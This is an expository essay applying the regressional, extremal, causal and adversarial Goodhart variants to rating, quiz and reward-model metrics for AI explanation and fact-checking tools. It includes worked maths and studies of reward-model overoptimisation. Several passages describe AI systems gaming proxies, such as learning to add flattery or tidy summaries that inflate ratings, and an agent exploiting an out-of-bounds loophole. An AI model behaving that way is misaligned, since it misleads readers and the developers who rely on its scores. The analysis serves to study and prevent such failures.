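# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart failures in measures of understanding, trust and accuracy

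## Epistemic metrics and the four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once people use it to steer. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom that a pattern that holds in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached much the same view of social programmes, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with having the idea first. Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in 1974, warned that the more weight social decisions put on an indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits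 Keith Hoskin with the later, better-known wording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. In 1997, with examination results in mind, Strathern wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as recorded in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*.

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of them in a 2017 post, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a fuller account. The paper uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse, and it names four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

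Tools that explain, answer or fact-check are unusually exposed to all four kinds of Goodhart failure, because nobody can directly observe what these tools are meant to achieve. Developers therefore need an epistemic metric, a number that stands for how well people understand, how well placed their trust is, or how accurate the answers and beliefs are.

### Three families of metric

Each metric is a proxy, M, for a goal, G. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, the philosopher Florian Boge counts truth, knowledge and understanding as candidates for goals worth having for their own sake, and treats predictive accuracy as a means to them. His example is AlphaFold2, a protein-structure model whose training objective rewards predicting the correct shape but includes nothing about how a protein folds into it. Biologists who wanted a mechanism did not get one, but that gap was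 obvious. Boge worries far more about misalignment that nobody intended or noticed. Goodhart failures are mostly of this kind, because the developers still believe that M tracks G.

People show that they understand a subject by what they can do with it, such as restating it, drawing a consequence or applying it to a new case. The easiest proxy to collect is a self-rating, which measures how well people feel they understand. A quiz straight after reading tests some of their actual understanding, though they may still remember the text itself. A delayed test, taken days later without the tool, comes closest to measuring understanding but takes the most effort. Self-ratings take only one tap per user, so they are the measure developers have in large numbers.

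The goal is appropriate reliance rather than more trust, which means following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Ratings on a survey scale ("I trust this tool") and counts of how often users take its advice both rise when people trust it more, whether or not it deserves that trust. If a tool is right four times in five, a user who accepts everything has a perfect acceptance rate and adopts every one of its errors. Reliance behaviour is informative only when evaluators score responses to right and wrong advice separately, which requires knowing which advice was right. Trust and adoption also reinforce each other. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay on tools that help people find out what is true, calls this "trust lock-in" and describes how it can let a mediocre early tool hold its place against better ones.

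Accuracy looks like the easiest of the three to measure, and for forecasts it can be, because the event either happens or doesn't, and a scoring rule turns the stated probability into points. Forecasts about the distant future, however, can't be checked in time to be useful. Where no such check exists, developers rely on raters' approval or on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Forethought describes the difficulty by asking what makes a conceptual clarification clarifying rather than just satisfying. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that a benchmark is valid only while its score correlates with the underlying capability, and that training on data containing the test items, selective reporting, and tuning towards raters' preferences all weaken that correlation.

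### One tool, one question

Suppose a reader pastes a disputed public claim into an AI system, such as that a rise in the minimum wage led to job losses in a region. The system writes a few paragraphs on what the claim means, what the evidence shows and where economists disagree. The reader then rates the statement "I understand this better now" on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". The developers tune the system on these ratings as a proxy for their goal, which is that the reader could explain the dispute unaided a week later and say what new finding would shift it.

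Ratings come in slowly, so developers usually add a second proxy, a reward model trained to predict the rating a reader would give, and optimise against its predictions. The best-known measurements of the effects come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller models to imitate it. Their experiment covers the gap between the imitation and the labels but, as they point out, not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. For the explaining tool, that second gap is the difference between feeling enlightened and being enlightened, and even a flawless reward model would not reduce it.

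Developers can use M for selection or for intervention. In selection, they choose among options that already exist. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a set of possible states, each with a goal value G(s) and a metric value M(s). A "regulator" (whoever acts on the metric) sees only M and keeps the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. The tool does something close to this when it drafts sixteen explanations and shows the one with the highest predicted rating. In intervention, the developers act to change the score itself by redesigning the page, rewording the question or teaching the system to end with a reassuring line. Tuning involves some of both, since it makes some existing kinds of draft more common and also adds features that the old drafts lacked.

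### Optimisation strength

How much damage a proxy does depends on how hard one pushes it. Optimisation strength is the distance a process moves outcomes towards high proxy values. For best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the top scorer, n itself is a measure. A more general one is KL divergence: take the outputs of the optimised system, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the original system. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the usual formula is

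KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

A draft's rank, u, is the share of all possible drafts that it beats on proxy score. For a single random draft, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n drafts has a rank below t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ, so the density of its rank is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

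With n = 2 the formula gives 0.19 nats, with n = 16 it gives 1.84, and with n = 1,000 it gives 5.91. Strength in this sense grows slowly with n, and Gao and colleagues needed n = 60,000 to reach about 10 nats. Added strength also brings smaller and smaller gains. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the chosen draft scores higher on the proxy than a fresh random one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is already 94 per cent at n = 16.

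Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers had used it as an equality. For a system with only two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. The formula therefore works well at moderate n for free-text explanations, where δ is tiny, but it can greatly overstate the divergence for a fact-checker that returns only "true" or "false".

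KL is also unsuitable for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step towards higher reward, produces a much larger KL than best-of-n for the same change in score. A model can change a lot in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

### The four variants

Regressional failure comes from noise. In the simplest model, M = G + noise, so a draft with a very high rating probably has a high G and probably also had some luck. Perhaps the raters were in a good mood or already agreed with the conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the result predictable disappointment, meaning that the winning explanation teaches less than its rating suggested. In the simplest cases, it is still likely to teach more than the other drafts. The developers have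 overestimated it and may have missed the best draft, but picking by rating has not made their readers worse off.

Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the score beyond the range where anyone had checked it. Suppose the developers confirmed, on ordinary drafts, that simpler explanations earn higher ratings and better results on a delayed test. The optimised tool then simplifies until it leaves out the dispute among economists, and the rating rises while understanding falls. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes. In model insufficiency, one rule governs the whole range, but the developers only approximated it. The benefit of simplicity always followed a curve, and the ordinary drafts covered a stretch where it looked straight. In regime change, the rule itself is different outside the range they checked. Readers weigh the argument until the writing reaches some level of polish,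 above which they simply reward a verdict that is easy to accept. Manheim and Garrabrant's own illustration is wind speed, which rises with height differently below and above the atmospheric boundary layer.

Causal failure needs an intervention. The developers observe that M and G go together, act to raise M, and break the link by the way they act. This can happen to people who understand the system perfectly well (a builder who fills a windy valley with windmills changes the wind). There are three subtypes:

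- In shared cause intervention, the developers act on something that drives both rating and understanding. Attentive readers learn more and give higher ratings, so the page now forces everyone to slow down. Understanding may well improve. But attention was what tied the two together, and once everybody has the same amount of it, differences between ratings reflect little except mood and taste. Choosing the next version by rating is then close to choosing at random.
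- In intermediary intervention, they act on a link between goal and metric. Understanding produces a feeling of ease, and the feeling produces the rating. Tidy headings and a neat closing summary can supply the ease directly, with no understanding behind it.
- Metric manipulation sets the number itself, for instance by having "completely" ticked in advance.

Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by whether the regulator created the incentive. Under what they call Campbell's law, the regulator did not create it, but an outside agent knows which metric the regulator will use and acts first. Suppose a lobby wants the minimum-wage claim believed and publishes pages for the tool to draw on. The developers' metric is M = G + X, where G is their goal and X is a confident tone that readers happen to reward. The lobby promotes pages using its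 own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero, this metric has no correlation with the lobby's goal across all pages. But the developers' selection favors pages with high X, so the correlation is positive among the pages that remain.

Cobra effects arise when the regulator itself created the incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In the normal cobra effect, a contractor whose bonus depends on the average rating may find an unmonitored way to raise it, such as asking for a rating only from readers who reached the last line. In the non-causal version, the contractor only selects harder on the rating than the developers would have, until noise or extrapolation makes the rating unreliable.

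### Telling the variants apart

When a score rises with no gain in the goal, the four mechanisms look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. Answering three questions is enough to tell them apart in most cases.

| Variant | Does the failure vanish if one only samples and does not intervene? | Does it appear inside the validated range? | Must another agent have a stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
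| Regressional | No | Yes | No |
| Extremal | No | No, only beyond it | No |
| Causal | Yes | It can | No |
| Adversarial | No, the other agent goes on acting | It can | Yes |

Suppose the average rating climbs from 4.8 to 6.1 over three months while results on a delayed test stay flat. The developers can go back to the old page and the old model, pick out the highly rated drafts, and test people who read them. If these readers do learn more, the rating was a sound way to choose drafts, and something in the redesign broke its link to learning. If they learn somewhat less than the ratings implied, at scores the developers had checked before launch, the cause is noise. If the ratings hold up to 5.5, where the original study ended, and fail above it, the failure is extremal. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between these last two failures to the difference between interpolation and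 extrapolation. Whatever the tests show, the developers should also ask whether anyone's bonus depends on the rating.

The same feature of a text can cause a regressional or a causal failure. If some drafts flatter the reader by chance, selecting drafts by rating also selects for flattery as part of the noise, which is a regressional failure. The failure is causal if a tool has learned to add flattery, because the tool is then manipulating the metric. The literature does not use these terms consistently. Gao and colleagues describe causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting on its score yields longer answers that are no better. They expect this to look like regressional failure in their data. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, it is regressional or extremal,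 because the developers overlooked a shared cause but only selected among answers. Manheim and Garrabrant's distinction is more useful for epistemic tools because it identifies the failures that a developer could prevent by not changing the text.

### Objections to the taxonomy

One of three complaints in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum reply to Garrabrant's post, is that "adversarial" is too broad. It covers incentives whose best-scoring outcome is the wrong one, incentives that mislead only along the way, and corrupted reporting, such as executives inflating the earnings that determine their bonuses. An example of the second kind is a software agent that was supposed to learn to cross a room but learned to walk straight out of bounds, because it lost points for staying and none for leaving. Another complaint is that the other variants have statistical definitions while the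 adversarial one depends on there being agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories are mutually exclusive or cover every case.

The reply's author softened on both points, and wanted to keep the category but subdivide it. Manheim responded that the 2018 paper had already described adversarial failure as the least worked out, and that his later work treats every multi-agent failure as one of the single-agent kinds, brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That seems right, and it also resolves the mismatch of definitions, because "regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how the relation broke, while "adversarial" describes who had a reason to break it. A failure can be both causal and adversarial, as when the contractor filters who gets asked, so the last column of the table above is better read as a separate axis.

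The remaining complaint is that "regressional" failure is not Goodhart's law. If taller people are generally better at basketball, choosing by height will miss the best player, but choosing by height does not make it a worse guide. The complaint is historically correct. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions of the time. Purchases of wedding rings may predict births, but if a government restricted the sale of rings, people would marry and have children without them. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), which Goodhart co-wrote, likewise centres on the costs of manipulation. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed, which was never formally stated.

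The regressional case is still worth keeping, because noise alone can produce the collapse that Goodhart's law describes. The basketball example assumes that the goal keeps rising with the metric at the top, which is true when the noise is well behaved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the metric is the goal plus a discrepancy, and finds that this assumption can fail. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous merits, and the metric and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A downturn in real understanding at very high ratings therefore does not prove that the score has left its validated range.

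Whether there are exactly four kinds of failure is also open. Garrabrant claimed only that there are "at least" four, and Demski and Garrabrant describe a possible fifth. If a system learns what people value, changing the people may be easier than satisfying them. They can see this as extremal, causal or a separate kind of failure. The explaining tool has a mild version of the problem. Readers who use it for a year may come to count a tidy summary as understanding. Their ratings would be sincere, and developers who had defined the goal by the readers' standards would find no gap between the ratings and the goal.

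## Regressional failure: selecting on noisy measures

The model M = G + noise gives exact answers if G and the noise both follow normal distributions, and if the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with G. The best estimate of G from a score then lies on a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the noise is independent of G, that covariance is just Var(G). For a draft that scores m, therefore,

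E[G | M = m] = μ + λ(m − μ), with λ = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)),

where μ is the average of G over all drafts. In the theory of mental tests λ is the reliability of the metric, and it equals the square of the correlation between M and G.

Because λ is positive, expected G rises with the score, so the top-scoring draft is the best choice. But because λ is less than 1, that draft's expected G is closer to the average than its score is. The gap is (1 − λ)(m − μ), which grows with the score, so the highest-scoring drafts are the ones whose scores overstate G the most, on average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four failures, one that affects every inexact metric.

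### A quiz that correlates 0.6 with understanding

Suppose a short quiz correlates 0.6 with real understanding, so λ is 0.36. If the average draft is set at zero and everything is measured in standard deviations of G across drafts, a draft that scores 3 on the quiz has an expected G of only 1.08. Of two random drafts, the one with the higher quiz score has the higher G about 70 per cent of the time.

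Now the tool writes n drafts and keeps the one that scores highest. On average, the best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. Selecting by quiz score yields 0.6 of these gains, which a perfect measure would yield in full.

| n | Gain with a perfect measure | Gain with the quiz | Winner's quiz score | Shortfall | Overestimate |
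|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 2.94 | 0.71 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 5.40 | 1.30 | 3.46 |

The shortfall is the understanding readers miss because the developers chose drafts using an imperfect metric. The overestimate is the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its real value. Both grow with n, but so does the gain. A team that goes from 16 drafts to 1,000 still nearly doubles what its readers learn, even though the winning score becomes more inflated.

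### Overestimate and shortfall

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the overestimate arises even when every estimate is right on average. Their basic case has three options, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of one. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. With thirty equally good options, it would be about 2 too high.

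As the options spread further apart, the overestimate falls, but the shortfall rises before it falls. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to that paper, gave new figures for three evenly spaced options after finding that a simulation error had made the overestimate look too small. When the gap between neighbouring options is zero, the overestimate is largest and the shortfall is zero, because all the options are equally good. When the gap is 1.0, the overestimate is 0.54 and the choice is right 73 per cent of the time, so the average shortfall is at least 0.27. When the gap is 3.0, the overestimate is 0.07 and the choice is right 98 per cent of the time.

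Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give an identity in which the overestimate equals the shortfall plus the amount by which the winner's score exceeds the value of the truly best option. In the quiz example with n = 16, the winner's score of 2.94 exceeds the best draft's real value of 1.77 by 1.17. Adding the shortfall of 0.71 gives the overestimate of 1.88.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian adjustment, which in this model is the shrinkage formula. Multiplying the winning score of 2.94 by 0.36 gives 1.06, which is what the draft is worth on average. But the formula multiplies every draft's score by the same number, so the same draft still wins. The developers have a better estimate of the draft's value, but their readers learn no more from it than before. In their simulations of experiments with real differences between the options, Berman and colleagues likewise found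 that the uncorrected estimate kept the shortfall lowest. Correction also tends to make estimates more variable, so a team may no longer be able to tell whether a new page beats the current one.

Shrinkage works on real data as a correction for the overestimate. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) took 167 online experiments at Meta that the company had later repeated on fresh samples. The unadjusted first results differed from the repeats by 1.280 thousandths on average. Uniform shrinkage cut the error to 1.121. A hybrid method, which shrinks very large effects less because some of them really are exceptional, cut it to 1.012.

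The repeats also provide the other remedy, a second independent measure. If the developers give the winning explanation to new readers with new questions, luck on the first quiz doesn't affect the second, and the expected score is 1.06. This again corrects the estimate but doesn't change which explanation they choose. The developers could instead give every draft both quizzes and choose on the average, which would correlate 0.73 with understanding and cut the shortfall at n = 16 from 0.71 to 0.48. The shortfall shrinks because they are choosing with a better metric, but the average will still overstate the new winner.

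Shrinkage does change the choice when some drafts have noisier scores than others. A score of 3 with a reliability of 0.36 shrinks to about 1.1, while a score of 2 with a reliability of 0.8 shrinks to 1.6. Shrinkage also matters when choices are made in stages. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019), which draws on seventeen experiments at Facebook, reports that shrunken estimates made sequential decisions more robust because the process kept exploring options close to the apparent best.

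### Where the noise comes from

A five-question quiz samples a small part of what a reader might have understood, so a draft that happens to cover those five points scores well. If a quiz of reliability λ is made k times longer with similar questions, its reliability becomes kλ / (1 + (k − 1)λ). Raising reliability from 0.36 to 0.8 would take about 36 questions instead of five, which is more than most readers of a paragraph on the minimum wage would answer.

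The formula covers only errors that average out. If readers can answer the questions by remembering the text, adding more questions will only measure their memory more precisely. Reliability estimated from repeated scores or agreement among raters therefore sets only an upper limit on the measure's correlation with the goal. That correlation cannot exceed the square root of the reliability and may be far lower.

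When answers are open-ended, scorers add noise of their own. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports how reliably human raters scored students' answers in a test of critical online reasoning, which resembles the delayed test more than a quick quiz. For the raters' combined scores, the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, ranged from 0.586 to 0.957. Krippendorff's alpha is a stricter index of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Only one scoring criterion had an alpha above 0.8, and only on two economics tasks.

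Ratings of AI answers are less reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human raters judging the accuracy, nuance and coherence of AI interpretations reached intraclass correlations of 0.492 to 0.545. A metric with a reliability of 0.5 can correlate at most 0.71 with anything else. Averaging the scores of three such raters would raise the reliability to 0.75, and the study found its averaged ratings acceptable. Averaging would help much less in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), where five experts rated answers about financial reports. Their alphas clustered near zero, and some were negative.

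Even careful raters can have low agreement, because λ depends on how much the drafts differ as well as on the noise. If all the drafts are about equally good, nearly all the variation in scores is noise. So if a tool improves until its drafts are similar in quality, its ratings will become less reliable even if its readers are as careful as before. In the quiz example, halving Var(G) while the noise stays the same lowers λ from 0.36 to 0.22.

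The same person may also judge the same answer differently on different occasions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. Verdicts of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the first verdict was "much better". Best-of-n depends on these fine distinctions, because the leading candidates out of many are usually close. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives more extreme examples. One annotator gave the same neutral AI answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, and a second gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. The researchers were looking for inconsistency, so these cases show how large the swings can be but are little evidence of how common they are.

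Trust scales appear to be the exception, but a scale can separate trusting people from wary ones almost perfectly and still be poor at telling a reliable fact-checker from an unreliable one. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item scale of trust in AI and reports Cronbach's alphas of .94 and .95 for its two parts. Alpha measures how closely the items of a scale move together. Some items do so because they nearly repeat each other, and the study found that two items about the system caring for people overlapped heavily. More importantly, alpha counts stable differences between people as signal. De Duro (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that trust rose with openness and extraversion, fell with neuroticism, and was lower among people who had never used such a model.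 For a developer comparing two versions of a tool, all of these differences are noise.

Prior knowledge has the same effect on quiz scores. If different readers see different drafts, a draft that happens to be read by a few economists will score well regardless of its content. Randomly assigning readers to drafts keeps this from becoming a bias, and testing readers beforehand removes much of the noise.

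### When noise alone does worse harm

So far, noise has only reduced the benefit of selection. Whether it can do more harm than that depends on the tail of its distribution, meaning how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. Suppose we keep only drafts that score at or above a high threshold m. A draft of merit g needs an error of at least m − g to pass, and the effect of the noise depends on how far the error typically exceeds that minimum.

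With normal noise, the more error a draft needs to reach the cutoff, the less its error tends to exceed that amount. High scores still favour good drafts, but they become less useful for distinguishing among the drafts selected. In the quiz example, the correlation between score and understanding falls from 0.6 over all drafts to 0.29 in the top tenth and 0.23 in the top hundredth, while average understanding rises from 1.05 in the top tenth to 1.60 in the top hundredth. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* uses "benign" for cases where the correlation goes to zero while the goal keeps rising. It also shows that this still happens when the goal and noise are somewhat correlated, provided they are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the noise.

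With exponentially distributed noise, the overshoot does not depend on the required error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses this case for a goal distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Above a certain threshold, the correlation between the measure and the goal is exactly zero and the expected value of the goal stays constant, so further selection neither helps nor hurts.

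The overshoot also explains the negative correlation that power-law noise can produce among the top scores. The density of such noise falls as a power of the error, x^−β, and the average overshoot is proportional to the error needed to clear the bar. With β = 3.5, it is two thirds of that error. A poor draft needs a larger error than a good one, so if it clears the bar, it lands further above it on average. The worst drafts that clear the bar therefore tend to have the highest scores. As the bar rises, the expected goal first climbs, then drops back to 0.5, so readers end up no better or worse off than if the draft had been picked at random.

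The two papers define "strong" Goodhart differently. The 2024 paper uses the term for a negative correlation among the top scores, while the 2025 paper reserves it for cases where the goal falls to its minimum and would count a return to the average as "weak". Both papers rely on noise that depends on the goal to produce a fall to the minimum. In the 2025 example, drafts with lower merit have errors with thicker tails, so selecting for high scores amounts to selecting for worthless drafts.

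How much selection is safe depends heavily on the tails of the goal and the noise. The 2024 paper gives a rough rule that a metric correlating 0.9 with the goal should not be used to pick anything narrower than the top 49 per cent, and that picking the top 1 per cent needs a correlation of 0.99995. The rule fits a bounded goal with power-law noise. Applied to the quiz with normal noise, it would rule out any selection, even though the best of 1,000 teaches 1.94 standard deviations more than average. Even when the goal and the noise both follow power laws, the downturn can come late. It starts only around the top one in four million in one of the paper's calculations, where the goal has the thinner tail. If the noise has the thinner tail, the correlation between metric and goal among top scores approaches 1.

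### The reward-model version

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask the same question about language models trained against a reward model. Developers usually add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model close to its original outputs. With heavy-tailed errors, this penalty can fail completely. If a fraction c/t of the tuned model's outputs have an error above t, the average reward rises by at least about c, however large t is. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of how much more frequent those outputs have become. Under a heavy tail, the original model already produced such outputs often enough that the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. The reward can therefore rise without limit while the model behaves almost exactly as before and is no more useful.

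By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors have light tails and are independent of the goal, loosening the penalty makes the goal grow without limit, as long as the goal has no upper bound. They then tested two open reward models on 30,000 random strings of tokens and, for the larger model, on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards were roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous case on random strings. A targeted search for high-reward strings found nothing extreme either. Using the best string found 1 per cent of the time would incur a penalty of about 13 nats and add about 0.02 to the average reward. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so this is modest evidence that heavy tails are not the usual reason quality falls under hard optimisation, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa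 and colleagues suspect instead that error and quality depend on each other.

### Can bounded ratings and quiz scores have such tails?

A rating that stops at 7 or a quiz that stops at five out of five has no tail, and Kwa and colleagues name a bounded reward as one way to prevent the catastrophic case. But a bound also limits what selection can gain. Suppose a tenth of all drafts would earn full marks on the quiz. Out of 1,000 drafts, about 100 tie for first place and the developers choose among them at random. The expected gain is then capped at 1.05 standard deviations, whereas an open-ended quiz of the same quality would have given 1.94. Clipping a metric that could run higher has a similar drawback. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

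A bounded metric also does not bound the error, M − G. If an explanation can mislead readers badly enough, G has a long lower tail, and a draft with a rating of 7 and a disastrous G has a very large positive error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* makes this point about deployed algorithms in general and calls it speculative, since the error is then far from independent of the goal. The problem is slight if the goal is performance on a delayed test of understanding, which is also bounded, but it becomes serious if the goal includes what readers go on to do with a false belief.

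Some epistemic metrics, such as reward-model scores, reading time and the number of times people share an answer, have no upper limit. Feedback can produce long tails in these metrics. The same paper simulates a recommendation system whose metric underestimates how quickly users come to want what they are shown. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best metric scored only 986 on the goal, out of a possible 56,539. The paper presents the simulation as a suggestive toy example, and the metric's error comes from a wrong assumption about users rather than from chance.

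For ordinary ratings, the more realistic danger is noise that varies in size from draft to draft. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which scores are right on average at every level of quality, but only middling drafts have any error, which is normally distributed. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling drafts, and stricter selection still picks them.

Something similar can happen on a seven-point scale. Suppose the average rating over all readers is a fair guide to the goal. Careful explanations of the minimum-wage dispute get a 5 from everyone. Partisan ones get a 7 from half of the readers and a 1 from the other half, for an average of 4. If three readers rate each draft, a partisan draft has a one in eight chance of getting three sevens. With eight drafts of each kind, a partisan one ranks first outright about 66 per cent of the time. With thirty readers per draft,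 that falls to 16 per cent. But with 500 drafts of each kind and thirty readers per draft, a partisan draft wins almost every time.

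## Extremal failure: pushing a score beyond the range where it was checked

Developers can measure noise before they start optimising, because it affects ordinary drafts as well as exceptional ones. But extremal failure appears only in drafts unlike any they have tested, so they cannot measure it in advance.

### A curve that looked straight

In model insufficiency, developers have only approximated a rule that holds everywhere. Manheim and Garrabrant write the metric as the goal plus an error term, which is negligible in the range where the developers learned the relation but grows outside it.

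Suppose that readers' understanding of the minimum-wage dispute depends on x, the number of pieces of evidence in an explanation. Each piece teaches them something but leaves less attention for the others, so their understanding is G(x) = x − x²/20. The developers have tested explanations with one to four pieces and fitted a straight line to the results, M(x) = 0.2 + 0.75x.

| Pieces of evidence | Understanding predicted by the line | Actual understanding |
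|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 7.70 | 5.00 |
| 16 | 12.20 | 3.20 |
| 20 | 15.20 | 0 |

Between one and four pieces, the line is never off by more than 0.11, which the noise of a short quiz would easily hide. With sixteen pieces, overloaded readers learn no more than they would have from four, though the metric predicts nearly four times as much. Because one curve covers the whole range, the developers could have found the bend by measuring ordinary drafts precisely enough, but they would have found it sooner by testing a few drafts with sixteen pieces.

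### A rule that stops applying

No amount of testing on ordinary drafts will reveal a change of regime that occurs outside their range. Suppose a system can state ten relevant facts about the minimum wage in a region, and the developers score its answers by the number of factual claims, n. Each true claim adds one to the goal, G, and each false claim subtracts one. Up to ten claims, G = n, so the score matches the goal exactly. Beyond ten, the system pads the answer with false claims, and G = 20 − n. At twenty claims G is zero, which tests on answers of ten or fewer claims would not have shown. Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

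The change can also be in the measuring instrument. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, so the damage is worse than its top readings indicate. Similarly, a rater with ten minutes can check three claims but not twenty-five, and as answers get longer, the rater increasingly rates how well informed they seem.

The number of facts a system knows varies from topic to topic, so accuracy averaged over many topics would fall gradually as answers get longer, even if each topic has a sharp limit.

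### Gao and colleagues' scaling laws

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, always marking the answer with the higher score as the better one. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

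The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues set the original model's average gold score to zero and fitted the gold score as a function of d = √KL. The constants in the fit, α and β, differ between the two methods and between proxies.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
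| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β. (This is the distance at which the maximum score occurs, though a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score itself.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1.

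Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

For best-of-n, the gold score declines slowly after its peak. If it peaked at n = 1,000, the formula implies that 91 per cent of the gain would remain at n = 60,000. The gain would not disappear entirely until n reached about fifty billion, far beyond the experiment's range.

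Gao and colleagues link the two constants to two kinds of Goodhart failure. They take α to reflect regressional failure, because noise alone should produce a straight line in d. The quiz that correlates 0.6 with understanding fits this pattern, because the gains in understanding of 1.06 at n = 16 and 1.94 at n = 1,000 both come to about 0.8 per unit of d. The winner's quiz score rises faster, by about 2.2 per unit. Gao and colleagues count this kind of gap between the slope of the proxy score and α as regressional.

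They attribute β, which bends the line downwards, mostly to extremal failure. They argue that if the noise is independent of quality and either normal or confined to a small range, the gold score must keep rising with the proxy score, but it did not. They infer this from the shape of the curve, and heavy-tailed noise could also produce a decline, though Kwa and colleagues found little sign of such noise in the reward models they examined. In reinforcement learning, β fell steadily as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. If their interpretation is right, a larger reward model mainly protects against extremal failure.

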